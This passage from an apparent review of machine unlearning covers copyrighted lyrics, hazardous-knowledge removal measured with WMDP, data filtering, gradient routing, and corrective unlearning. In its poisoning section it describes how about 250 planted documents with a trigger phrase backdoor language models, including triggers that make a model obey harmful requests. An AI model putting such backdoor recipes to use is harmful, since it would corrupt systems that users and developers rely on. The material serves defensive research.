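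The forget sets also differed in size. For the larger OLMo model, the text of the requested works supplied 67,323 passages, while no search supplied more than 6,381, so the model received over ten times as much unlearning when the text itself was used. Size doesn't fully explain the differences in results, because in Llama, a keyword search that produced 6,350 passages reduced recitation of the requested works by 16.7%, less than another that produced only 2,901.

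Small gaps in a forget set may not matter much. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) reports that hiding up to about 30% of the forget text had little effect on unlearning. But that experiment hid parts of known examples, whereas a search for text to forget can miss whole documents and return irrelevant ones.

### How UNDIAL lowers one word at a time

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, set out to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent causes. Their method has three steps:

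1. Run the original model on a passage from the forget set and record its raw score for every possible next token.
2. Subtract a fixed number, γ, from the score of the token that actually comes next.
3. Convert the scores back into probabilities and train the model to match them.

If the original probability of the real token is p, the new target is

p′ = p·e^(−γ) / (p·e^(−γ) + 1 − p).

The other tokens split the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. Suppose the next word of a lyric is "rain", and the model gives "rain" 90%, "snow" 6% and "light" 4%. With γ = 3, the targets are about 31%, 41% and 28%. With γ = 10, the value used in CleanSlate, "rain" drops to 0.04%, while "snow" gets 60% and "light" 40%.

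These targets stay fixed during training, so the loss reaches a minimum when the model's probabilities match them, whereas gradient ascent has no such end point. Eldan and Russinovich used a similar idea for Harry Potter, but their method also required a second model trained on the books.

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on a model with 125 million weights, using 15,000 passages that models of its family are known to recite. They measured how much of the passages the model still reproduced and how closely its other writing resembled human text (scored with MAUVE, where higher is better).

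| Method | Overlap with the memorised passages | Resemblance to human text |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| NPO, light | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| NPO, stronger | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 |

The two methods were about equal at light settings, but NPO ruined the model's writing at stronger settings. UNDIAL also made the writing considerably worse. This decline did not show up in six standard question-answering tests, where the average score was 0.503 before unlearning and 0.499 with γ = 10.

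That is a reason to be cautious about UNDIAL's results in CleanSlate, where the general-skills average comes mostly from tests with short or checkable answers. The next table shows the averages for three models when the forget set was the text of the requested works.

| Method | Fall in recitation, requested works | Fall in recitation, other works | Questions about the works, change in points | General skills, change in points |
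|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −9.6 | −5.1 |
| UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −1.2 | −5.9 |

UNDIAL stopped the models from reciting the requested works and, on average, left their general skills intact, but it did almost nothing to protect other works. With search-based forget sets, UNDIAL lowered the same models' general skills scores by an average of 1.3 to 5.3 points. RMU lowered them far more (12.7 to 20.5 points). SimNPO lowered them less (0.2 to 0.6 points), but it had also removed much less recitation.

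The skill scores may vary a lot between runs. Llama lost an average of 10.4 points when trained with SimNPO on the text of 50 works, but 1.5 points with 100 works. There is no obvious reason why targeting more works would do less damage, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

### Why models stopped reciting other works

Jha and colleagues suspect that other works suffered because they share text with the requested ones. If so, songs that share many phrases with the requested songs should suffer most, and songs that share none should suffer little. The benchmark does not break down its results by how much text the works share.

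Two papers offer some indirect support. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that the effects of unlearning weaken with distance from the forget set, in every setting it tested. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained examples whose activations are closest to those of the forget set lose the most. But two songs with no line in common can produce similar activations because both consist of short, rhyming lines.

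Shared text is also unlikely to explain the size of the drop. After SimNPO training on the text of 50 works, the number of passages from other works that could be extracted from Llama fell from 11,130 to almost none, a drop that rounds to 100.0%. Songs share stock phrases, but it is unlikely that nearly every passage the model could recite from thousands of other works overlapped with those 50.

Unlearning may instead weaken recitation in general. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They collected 1,000 passages that a model with 7 billion weights could recite, then used half of them to train BalancedSubnet, an existing method that switches off selected weights. Recitation of the other half also fell, from 99.9% to 6.0%. They had already removed near-duplicates, so text shared between the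 halves can hardly explain the drop.

Recitation of famous quotations fell less, to 60.0%. This suggests that the effect is stronger for text that resembles the forget set. But the quotations are also harder to suppress, because the model had to supply only the last eight tokens of sentences that appear in many documents.

Merullo and colleagues also reduced recitation without training on a forget set, though they used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. Their edit keeps the patterns in the weights that many kinds of text rely on and removes those that matter only to a few examples. Recitation fell to 3.4% for the ordinary passages and 16.1% for the quotations. After the edit, the model scored 95% to 106% of its original level on logical reasoning, but only 66% to 74% on mathematics and 74% to 86% on recalling facts.

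Research on the inner structure of a much smaller model suggests the same thing. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the connections involved in reciting Wikipedia passages. The connections that could block recitation of these passages also blocked it for code, emails and web pages, but those that could start recitation were more specific to one kind of text.

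Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) concluded in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that removing recitation would be very difficult without making the model worse. They found that only some words in a recited passage depend on a memorised trigger, and that the model fills in the rest with its ordinary knowledge of language. UNDIAL's steady test scores after training on the text of the requested works are evidence against this conclusion, but the decline in writing quality that Dong and colleagues measured supports it.

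Two features of CleanSlate make broad losses more likely. A small drop in the model's confidence at each word can push a passage below the threshold, so slightly weakening all recitation is enough to remove many passages from the count. Also, all 1,646 passages in the retain set came from Wikipedia and none were songs, so the training never rewarded a model for continuing to recite other lyrics. The model may have learned to avoid the expected next word in anything that looks like a song.

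Shared text probably caused some of the damage, but a broader weakening fits the size of the losses better. It is still unclear whether the weakening affects all recitation or mainly lyrics. Adding other songs to the retain set would help answer this, as would testing whether the models can still recite other kinds of text, such as software licences. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns books, is better designed in this respect because, for some authors, it puts certain books in the forget set and keeps the others in the retain set.

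Whether this loss matters depends on who is affected. A record company won't mind if a model also stops reciting its competitors' songs, and a developer worried about further lawsuits may welcome it. But users may have good reasons to ask for a poem or speech that is out of copyright, and a developer who weakens all recitation will take those texts away too.

### Very little evidence about books

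CleanSlate includes books but reports no unlearning results for books alone, even in its appendices. The sizes of the requests indicate that most of the results come from songs. The 50 works requested for Llama contained 8,513 passages, about 170 each. Because a new passage starts every ten characters, 170 passages cover roughly the length of a song lyric. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, according to Cooper and colleagues, so it would produce about 27,000 passages. The requests for the four smaller models contained between 8,084 and 10,128 passages, so none of them can have included a whole novel of that length. The requests for the two larger models must have included some longer works, but the published scores combine these with the songs.

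The other works are a different mix of songs and books. CleanSlate has about 4 million passages. If the average song has 170, about 800,000 of them come from songs and the rest from books. Some of the 11,130 passages that Llama could recite from other works may therefore have come from books. If so, Llama lost the ability to recite those too, after a request that must have consisted mostly of songs. That would be strong evidence that unlearning weakens recitation in general, but Jha and colleagues don't say how many of the passages came from books.

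Good results on songs also don't show that the same training would stop a model from reciting a book it has memorized almost perfectly. If a model gives each of 25 tokens a probability of 99%, it continues the passage correctly 78% of the time. Lowering each probability by ten percentage points was enough to take the earlier example below the threshold, but here it would still leave a chance of about 5%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights recites much of the first Harry Potter book with token probabilities about this high, and CleanSlate did not test a model of that size.

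## Removing hazardous knowledge

A developer who wants a model to be unable to help someone build a biological weapon has to remove an ability, which is harder to specify than a song because nobody can list all the training text that contributes to it. Some of that text comes from specialist papers, but much of it is ordinary biology that students and doctors need. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call such abilities entangled. A model trained without the specialist papers might still learn enough from general sources, but leaving those out too would make it useless for biology. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, the developer has some examples of a concept and wants to remove the whole concept.

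### The WMDP questions

The usual test for this task is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 together with RMU. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. A public test built from real weapons instructions would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge close to the hazard, such as an earlier stage of the work or a single component. Experts also discarded any question they considered sensitive.

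A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to be of much help, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

To remove the biology, Li and colleagues ran RMU, which scrambles a model's activations, on research papers related to the questions but not on the questions themselves. The retain set was text from Wikipedia. These were the results in 2024, where guessing would score 25%:

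| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The three older methods in the comparison did much worse. The one that lowered Zephyr's biology score the most, to 43.8%, also lowered its MMLU score by seven points.

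Although the MMLU averages were steady, Zephyr's scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the targets, dropped sharply. Its scores in college biology and computer science held up. Li and colleagues did not try to remove hazardous chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model that had never read the specialist papers could use such clues, so it would probably score well above the 25% expected from guessing. The 31% scored after RMU therefore looks more like a failure to process the questions than a lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues conceded that RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. Later tests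 recovered knowledge that RMU and similar methods had supposedly removed.

WMDP and RMU are both still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports a new method that lowers WMDP scores further than RMU does and keeps MMLU scores slightly higher. Yoon and colleagues would count this as better suppression, since WMDP doesn't compare the model with a retrained one and measures only how badly it does on the chosen subjects.

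### A skill that outlasts its examples

WMDP tests knowledge of facts, but a model can also learn derived capabilities, general skills that don't depend on recalling the training data. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a model on mathematical reasoning generated by another company's model, without that company's permission, and later has to remove the data's influence.

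In an invented example, a model retrained without the data solves 40% of the problems in the data and 40% of new problems of the same kind. The model in use solves 95% and 60%, respectively. The developer then trains it to refuse every problem in the data, which lowers its score on those problems to 0% but leaves its score on new ones at 60%. This would look like complete success on a test containing only the old problems. Compared with the retrained model, though, it scores 40 points too low on the old problems and 20 points too high on the new ones. The extra 20 points come from the skill that the developer was supposed to remove.

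Yoon and colleagues therefore want tests to include new problems. If retraining is too expensive, a copy of the model saved just before it was trained on the unauthorised data may be a reasonable substitute for the retrained model.

A developer worried about weapons wants the model to lose the ability to help make them, even if it could have learned this entirely from textbooks. So even a perfect match to a model retrained without the hazardous data might not be enough.

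### Filtering the training data

A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can filter hazardous text out of the training data. The model is then, by definition, trained without the forget set, but the forget set includes only the text the filter catches.

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches for terms on a blocklist and accepts about 92% of the documents. A small language model then sorts the rest into documents to keep and documents to discard. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training.

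Much of what such filters discard is harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when this hazardous-biology filter caught 98% of the targeted documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were real targets.

The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when they had to evaluate each answer without being shown the others. When shown all four options, they scored slightly higher than unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations much as RMU does. Clues in the options may explain this, although O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

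The filtered models also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on related text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in general abilities. But their test of ordinary biology left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the target, so it could not detect harm in the area where RMU did so much damage.

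Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, and the two methods together did better than either alone, but no combination withstood every test. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data. This did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to exploit clues in the questions.

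Filtering out whole documents is crude, since an otherwise harmless page may contain one hazardous paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites the example of GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from sentences scattered through English pages. The paper's method filters single tokens. A classifier marks the unwanted ones, and the training program either ignores them when it adjusts the weights or replaces them with a blank. The models tested, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous skills, so Rathi and Radford instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

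Token filtering made the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. After token filtering, the model scored close to chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Token filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

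Rathi and Radford also tested the common objection that a model has to know a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones. But medicine is a large field with a distinctive vocabulary, and knowledge useful for weapons may be harder to separate from related biology.

It is difficult to tell how closely commercial practice resembles these experiments. Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading developers use basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta dated 2024 and 2025. None of the similar statements that O'Brien and colleagues examined in 2025 gave precise details of what the company had filtered, how much it had removed or how it had checked the result.

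### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A model can still learn from any hazardous document that a filter misses. Gradient routing, a method from Cloud and colleagues, is meant to handle these missed documents by reserving some of the model's weights for the unwanted subject. The whole model still helps to predict text labelled as hazardous, but in the chosen layers, training on that text changes mainly the reserved weights. The developer deletes the reserved weights after training.

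This can work on unlabelled text through what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned about viruses from labelled pages, they also help the model predict unlabelled pages about viruses. The model makes smaller errors on those pages, so the other weights learn less from them.

Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. They tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. When they had labelled every such story, filtering those stories out of the training data was the hardest method to reverse. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

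They then trained a model with 700 million weights and reserved some of them for just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting those weights at first harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text even more than its predictions of virology text, so the model needed a short round of repair training. After a recovery test, its loss was 0.182 higher than before on WMDP's biology papers and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. This means the model gave a typical token about 17% less probability in the papers and 3% less in ordinary text. The removal was selective, but the model had lost only a modest part of its ability to predict the papers.

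Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the units that carry information between words) and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other text, the program switched those weights off so the model learned to work without them. The remaining text trained the whole model normally.

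They compared this with a filter that dropped biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. When the models performed equally well on other subjects, theirs was worse at biology than either filtered model. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6%, measured in computation.

It was also about as hard to reverse as filtering. The model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to match an ordinary model, the same as with the stricter filter, compared with 85 million for the weaker filter and 13 million for RMU. It may have been harder to reverse partly because its general performance was slightly poorer. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less fully trained model that had used the weaker filter, the difference disappeared in the later stages.

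In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes from the reserved weights. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If they had filtered out the labelled text instead, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens as usual. The share that escaped was smaller in larger models, but even the largest model they compared was far smaller than commercial ones.

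These models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so Shilov and colleagues could measure only how well the models predicted text. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training data, probably far more than hazardous text does in practice. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) applies the same idea to models built from separate experts, moving the hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove.

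Confinement has a practical advantage over filtering because one training run produces two models. The developer can keep the complete model for vetted researchers and release the one with the reserved weights removed.

### A layer of defence or false assurance

Li and colleagues present unlearning as one safeguard among several. If a user gets around a model's refusal training, the model can reveal less because the hazardous knowledge has been removed. They also suggest releasing the reduced model to the public and giving approved virologists and security researchers access to the full one, because removing dual-use knowledge can hurt defenders as much as attackers.

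For a model that runs only on a company's servers, suppressing hazardous knowledge may be enough. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) write in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, that controlling the output may be sufficient for harmful knowledge, while legal deletion may require real removal. The company can also monitor how people use the model and withdraw it if a safeguard fails.

It can't do this once people have downloaded the weights. O'Brien and colleagues still consider filtering worthwhile in that case, mainly because it makes misuse harder and more expensive. They admit that the amount of further training their models resisted is not large in absolute terms. But they expect good text on the hazardous subject to be scarce, and assembling it might take tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. They also say that the relationship between this effort and its results is poorly understood,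 so we can largely only guess how big the obstacle is.

The opposing worry is that a developer will take a low test score as proof that the knowledge is gone, and so release the weights or relax other safeguards. The history of RMU gives this worry some basis. In 2024 Li and colleagues reported that simple classifiers could extract almost no answers from the model's activations, and took this as a sign that the method did more than hide the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious about their own results, noting that another attack might extract more than theirs did. Rathi and Radford go further, arguing that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. The risk of false assurance is therefore greatest for methods applied after training.

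Filtering and confinement avoid much of that problem, but a model without the facts may be able to look them up. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the information with a search tool gains little from the model. That argument is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for a model that can combine many facts into a plan, an ability that WMDP doesn't measure. The filtering and confinement experiments all used models with fewer than 7 billion weights, and none tested whether a much stronger model could work out the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

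## Removing wrong, poisoned and outdated data

Developers remove hazardous knowledge, which is usually true, to make a model worse at a subject. Training data can also be wrong, because a photo was mislabeled, an attacker planted a web page, or a fact changed after training ended. In these cases, the developer wants the model to get better at the affected subject, because users will keep asking about it.

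### How little bad data it takes

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a fault that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger and, in this case, makes the model produce gibberish.

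The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though the planted share was about 20 times smaller. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

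When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In another test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text weakened that backdoor, but only slowly.

These numbers probably don't apply to ordinary falsehoods. A rare trigger phrase rarely appears elsewhere in the training data, so nothing there contradicts the planted documents, but a false claim about a common drug is contradicted by thousands of accurate pages.

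False medical facts can be hard to notice once they are in a model. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers directly changed 1.1% of a model's weights and tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical facts. The model repeated the errors but did as well as before on other biomedical tasks, so a good score on a general medical test is weak evidence that a model is free of specific errors. The researchers didn't train the model on false text, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of it would produce the same result.

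### When only some of the bad data has come to light

Developers rarely find all the bad data. They may check a random sample of a huge dataset by hand, or get a tip about a single source. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, define the task of repairing a model under these conditions. Let S_bad be all the corrupted training examples, and let the forget set, S, be the part that the developer has found. The share found is

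α = |S| / |S_bad|.

The affected area is every input on which the bad data makes the model worse. If an attacker has taught a classifier to mislabel photos with a white patch in one corner, the affected area includes every photo with such a patch, even one that somebody takes next year. Corrective unlearning should raise the corrected accuracy,

Pr[M(x) = y, for x in the affected area],

where M is the changed model and y is the true answer. It should also leave accuracy on all other inputs as it was. Traces of the bad examples may stay in the weights, since nobody is asking for privacy.

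The usual standard of comparison, the retrained model A(D ∖ S), fails here because its training data still contains the undiscovered bad examples. The developer wants to match A(D ∖ S_bad), but can't train that model without a complete list of the bad data. In the earlier cases, retraining was too expensive; here it may also give the wrong result. Triantafillou and colleagues consider corrective unlearning a clear case of what they call unlearning, as opposed to untraining, because the removal has to extend beyond the examples supplied.

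Goel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. For one attack, they added a white patch covering 0.3% of the pixels to each of 500 photos and gave them all the same wrong label. In a separate test, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, a mistake that unclear instructions to human labellers could also cause.

Retraining without the forget set worked well when that set contained all the bad photos. It had no effect on the white-patch backdoor when the developer had found less than 80% of the patched photos. At 80%, about 100 patched photos remained among almost 50,000, which was enough to maintain the backdoor. With the cats and dogs, retraining improved the results steadily as the developer found a larger share of the bad photos.

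Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) worked much better against the patch. It compares how strongly each weight affects the model's errors on the forget set and on the retain set, then shrinks the weights that disproportionately affect errors on the forget set. It removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 50 of the 500 photos. But it also lowered accuracy on unaffected photos by an average of 8.9 percentage points, and it did not help with the cats and dogs.

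Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to where the two faults are in the weights. For the white patch, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the forget set as to the retain set, but for the swapped labels, no weight reached 200 times. A backdoor that links one visual cue to one label seems to depend on a small number of weights, while confusion between two kinds of animal is spread over many.

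The experiments assume that the bad data the developer finds is a random sample of all the bad data. That is reasonable if the developer inspects the data at random, but a tip about one website may turn up only one of several kinds of planted page. The experiments also leave out cases where the developer puts good data into the forget set by mistake.

### One wrong label and a planted pattern

Suppose 500 photos have random wrong labels and the developer finds 250 of them. A model retrained without those 250 will probably classify them correctly. It may still repeat the wrong labels of the other 250, but these hardly affect how it classifies new photos. Now suppose all 500 photos have the same white patch and the same wrong label. If the developer again removes only 250, the retrained model learns the same rule from the rest, so it still mislabels almost every photo with the patch, including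 the removed ones.

The memorisation score measures how much a training example affects the model's answer to that same example, and it detects only the first kind of error. The cat labelled "chair" has a high score, but a single patched photo scores near zero because the model learns the same thing from the 499 others. A developer who inspected only highly memorised examples would probably find the cat but miss the patched photos.

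Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, use "regularity" to mean how much the corrupted examples have in common. Random wrong labels have low regularity, swapped cat and dog labels have more, and a planted trigger has the most. They found that existing methods tended to work only for one level of regularity, or only when the developer had found nearly all the bad data, and to fail badly otherwise.

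One of these methods is Potion, which Schoepf and others developed earlier to improve on SSD. It shrinks more and more weights until the model stops giving the planted label to the known bad photos. In tests where anywhere from one to all of the bad photos were known, Potion corrected 93.7% of the poison's effect, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. The average loss of accuracy was 1.4 percentage points with Potion and 5.7 with SSD. But Potion relies on the fault being concentrated in a few weights. When the bad photos have nothing in common, it damages the whole model.

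REM is meant to work for all levels of regularity. It collects the corruption in a part of the model that the developer can throw away:

1. Add new, untrained neurons to the model.
2. Apply NPO, the method whose push fades as an answer becomes unlikely, to the known bad photos until the original part of the model no longer gives the wrong labels. This also harms its general accuracy.
3. Repair the damage by training on the full dataset, including the bad photos. Each photo uses all the original neurons and some of the new ones, and the known bad photos all share the same new ones. Meanwhile, NPO continues to push the wrong labels out of the original part.
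4. Delete the new neurons.

The shared neurons become the easiest place for the model to store the corruption, including corruption from undiscovered photos with the same pattern. Gradient routing uses a similar idea for hazardous knowledge, but it has to be applied during the original training, while REM can start from an ordinarily trained model.

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 photos in each test. The table averages results over the three levels of regularity and over ten known shares of the corrupted photos, from 10% to 100%.

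| Method | Corrupted photos now classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test photos |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining without the known bad photos | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

On average, retraining scored lower than even gradient ascent, which did so badly at removing invented authors. Results varied widely, though, and gradient ascent still failed on some combinations of regularity and known share. On a score that multiplies the two columns, REM led gradient ascent by 18 points here but by only 6 with another type of network and photos of house numbers. All the tests used image classifiers, so it is unknown whether REM would remove a false claim from a language model.

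The alternative is to look for the rest of the bad data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from as little as one input that the model gets wrong and traces the error back to the training examples responsible. Retraining the model without them undid several kinds of poisoning. But Goel and colleagues point out that when only a small sample of the bad data is known and the manipulation is subtle, theory suggests that finding the rest may be impossible.

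### Failures with a complete list

Even with a complete list of the bad data, a developer may not be able to remove its effects without retraining. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving them every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. No method removed the effects of every kind of poison tested.

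One attack lowers a classifier's accuracy on everything. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 1,250 poisoned photos, or 2.5% of the data:

| Method | Accuracy on test photos |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Further training on the retain set | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining of the last layers only | 43.3% |
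| Gradient ascent | 10.0% |

SCRUB pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set and keeps it close to its old answers on other data. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, SCRUB recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy against this attack, although they describe it as failing completely. Gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing among ten classes.

Further training on the retain set did best here, but it typically failed against attacks with a narrower target. In one, small changes to the training photos make the model misclassify a particular test photo. In another, poisoned film reviews containing a chosen word, such as "Disney", make a fine-tuned GPT-2 model give the verdict the attacker wants on any review with that word. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poison in the image classifier but did not bring a similar improvement in GPT-2.

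Pawelczyk and colleagues also used poisoned data to test unlearning. They added faint random noise to 1.5% of the training photos and recorded it. The noise had little effect on accuracy, but the trained model's responses to small changes in a photo correlated with the recorded noise. Most unlearning methods appeared to work when checked with a standard membership inference attack, but the noise test still found traces of the deleted photos after every method.

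The researchers propose two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move the weights much further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a method with limited computation may not move them all the way back. The movement is also nearly at right angles to the changes that clean data produces, so training on clean data does little to reverse it. The researchers tested both ideas only on simple linear models, which have a single best set of weights. *MUBox* (2025) also found that unlearning results depended heavily on the type of poison and the setting, even when the developer had identified all the poisoned data.

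### From a wrong answer to the right one

Removing a wrong answer from a model doesn't necessarily make it give the right one. Suppose a classifier gives a patched photo of a cat the label "plane" with a probability of 95%, "dog" with 2% and "cat" with 1%, and divides the remaining 2% among seven other classes. Lowering the probability of "plane" far enough makes "dog" the most likely label. The attack no longer works, but the classifier still mislabels the photo.

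When there are only two possible answers, pushing the model away from the wrong one is enough, because the other must be right. Goel and colleagues repeated the white-patch attack on medical scans that either do or do not show cancer that has spread to a lymph node. SCRUB had done poorly on CIFAR, but on the scans it corrected many errors even when the developer had found only a small part of the poisoned data.

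Questions to a language model usually have many possible answers, so after deletion its output is often a guess, as it was for questions about TOFU's invented authors. Schoepf and colleagues cite experiments in which standard unlearning methods could fail to restore the knowledge a language model had before training on corrupted data.

For such errors, the developer can replace the fact, train the model to respond "I don't know", or have the system look up the answer. An outdated fact about a fictional ferry company, Norvik Lines, shows how the three differ. Lars Holm ran the company until 2021, when Anna Berg took over, and Omar Haddad succeeded her in March 2026. A model whose training data ends in 2025 gives Berg's name when asked who runs Norvik.

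Deleting every document that names Berg as chief executive could make the answer worse. The older documents still name Holm, so the retrained model may give his name, which is five years out of date. It would also lose the correct answer to "Who ran Norvik in 2023?" The documents about Berg were accurate when written, and the developer has no reason to remove that history.

An engineer could replace the fact with a weight edit such as ROME, so that the model answers "Omar Haddad". The user then gets a useful answer without an internet connection. But the edit is tied to the company's name, so the model may still not know Haddad's job when asked about him. It may also wrongly say that Haddad ran Norvik in 2023. If the model has learned that Norvik's chief executive used to be a ship's captain, because Berg was, it may now say the same of Haddad. When Haddad leaves, the model will need another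 edit, and repeated edits gradually damage its other knowledge.

A perfect edit is also harder to define. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest comparing the edited model with one trained on the correct facts from the start. Xu and colleagues add that an edit shows the old fact has been removed only to the extent that someone has tested for its remaining effects. For example, a model that answers "Haddad" to one question may still mention Berg in a summary of the ferry industry.

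The developer could train the model to reply that it doesn't know who runs Norvik now. That reply won't become false when Haddad leaves, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to write to the chief executive. The training may also have little effect on other kinds of request, as Krishnan and colleagues found with their invented biographies. The model might decline to name Norvik's chief executive when asked, but still put Berg's name at the bottom of a draft press release.

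**Looking it up.** The system could search the web, find Norvik's current staff page and add it to the prompt. The model can then answer "Haddad", and its answer will stay correct after the next change if Norvik updates the page. The same search can find who ran the company in 2023. But the weights still favour "Berg", so the old answer may return if the search is switched off or finds an article from 2024. Xu and colleagues also warn that search indexes, temporary copies of pages and an assistant's saved memories can bring back information that a developer has removed from the model.

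For a job that passes to someone new every few years, the best of the three options is to have the model look up who holds it, and ideally express uncertainty when it can't search. Replacement makes more sense for a fact that won't change but that the model gets wrong, such as somebody's date of birth.

### The duty to correct personal data

In Europe, a wrong date of birth can also be a legal problem. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

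In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children*, OpenAI had refused to erase or update the date, saying it could not change information already in the system and could only block its use on certain prompts. This kind of suppression can stop a wrong answer but doesn't supply the right one. The case was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

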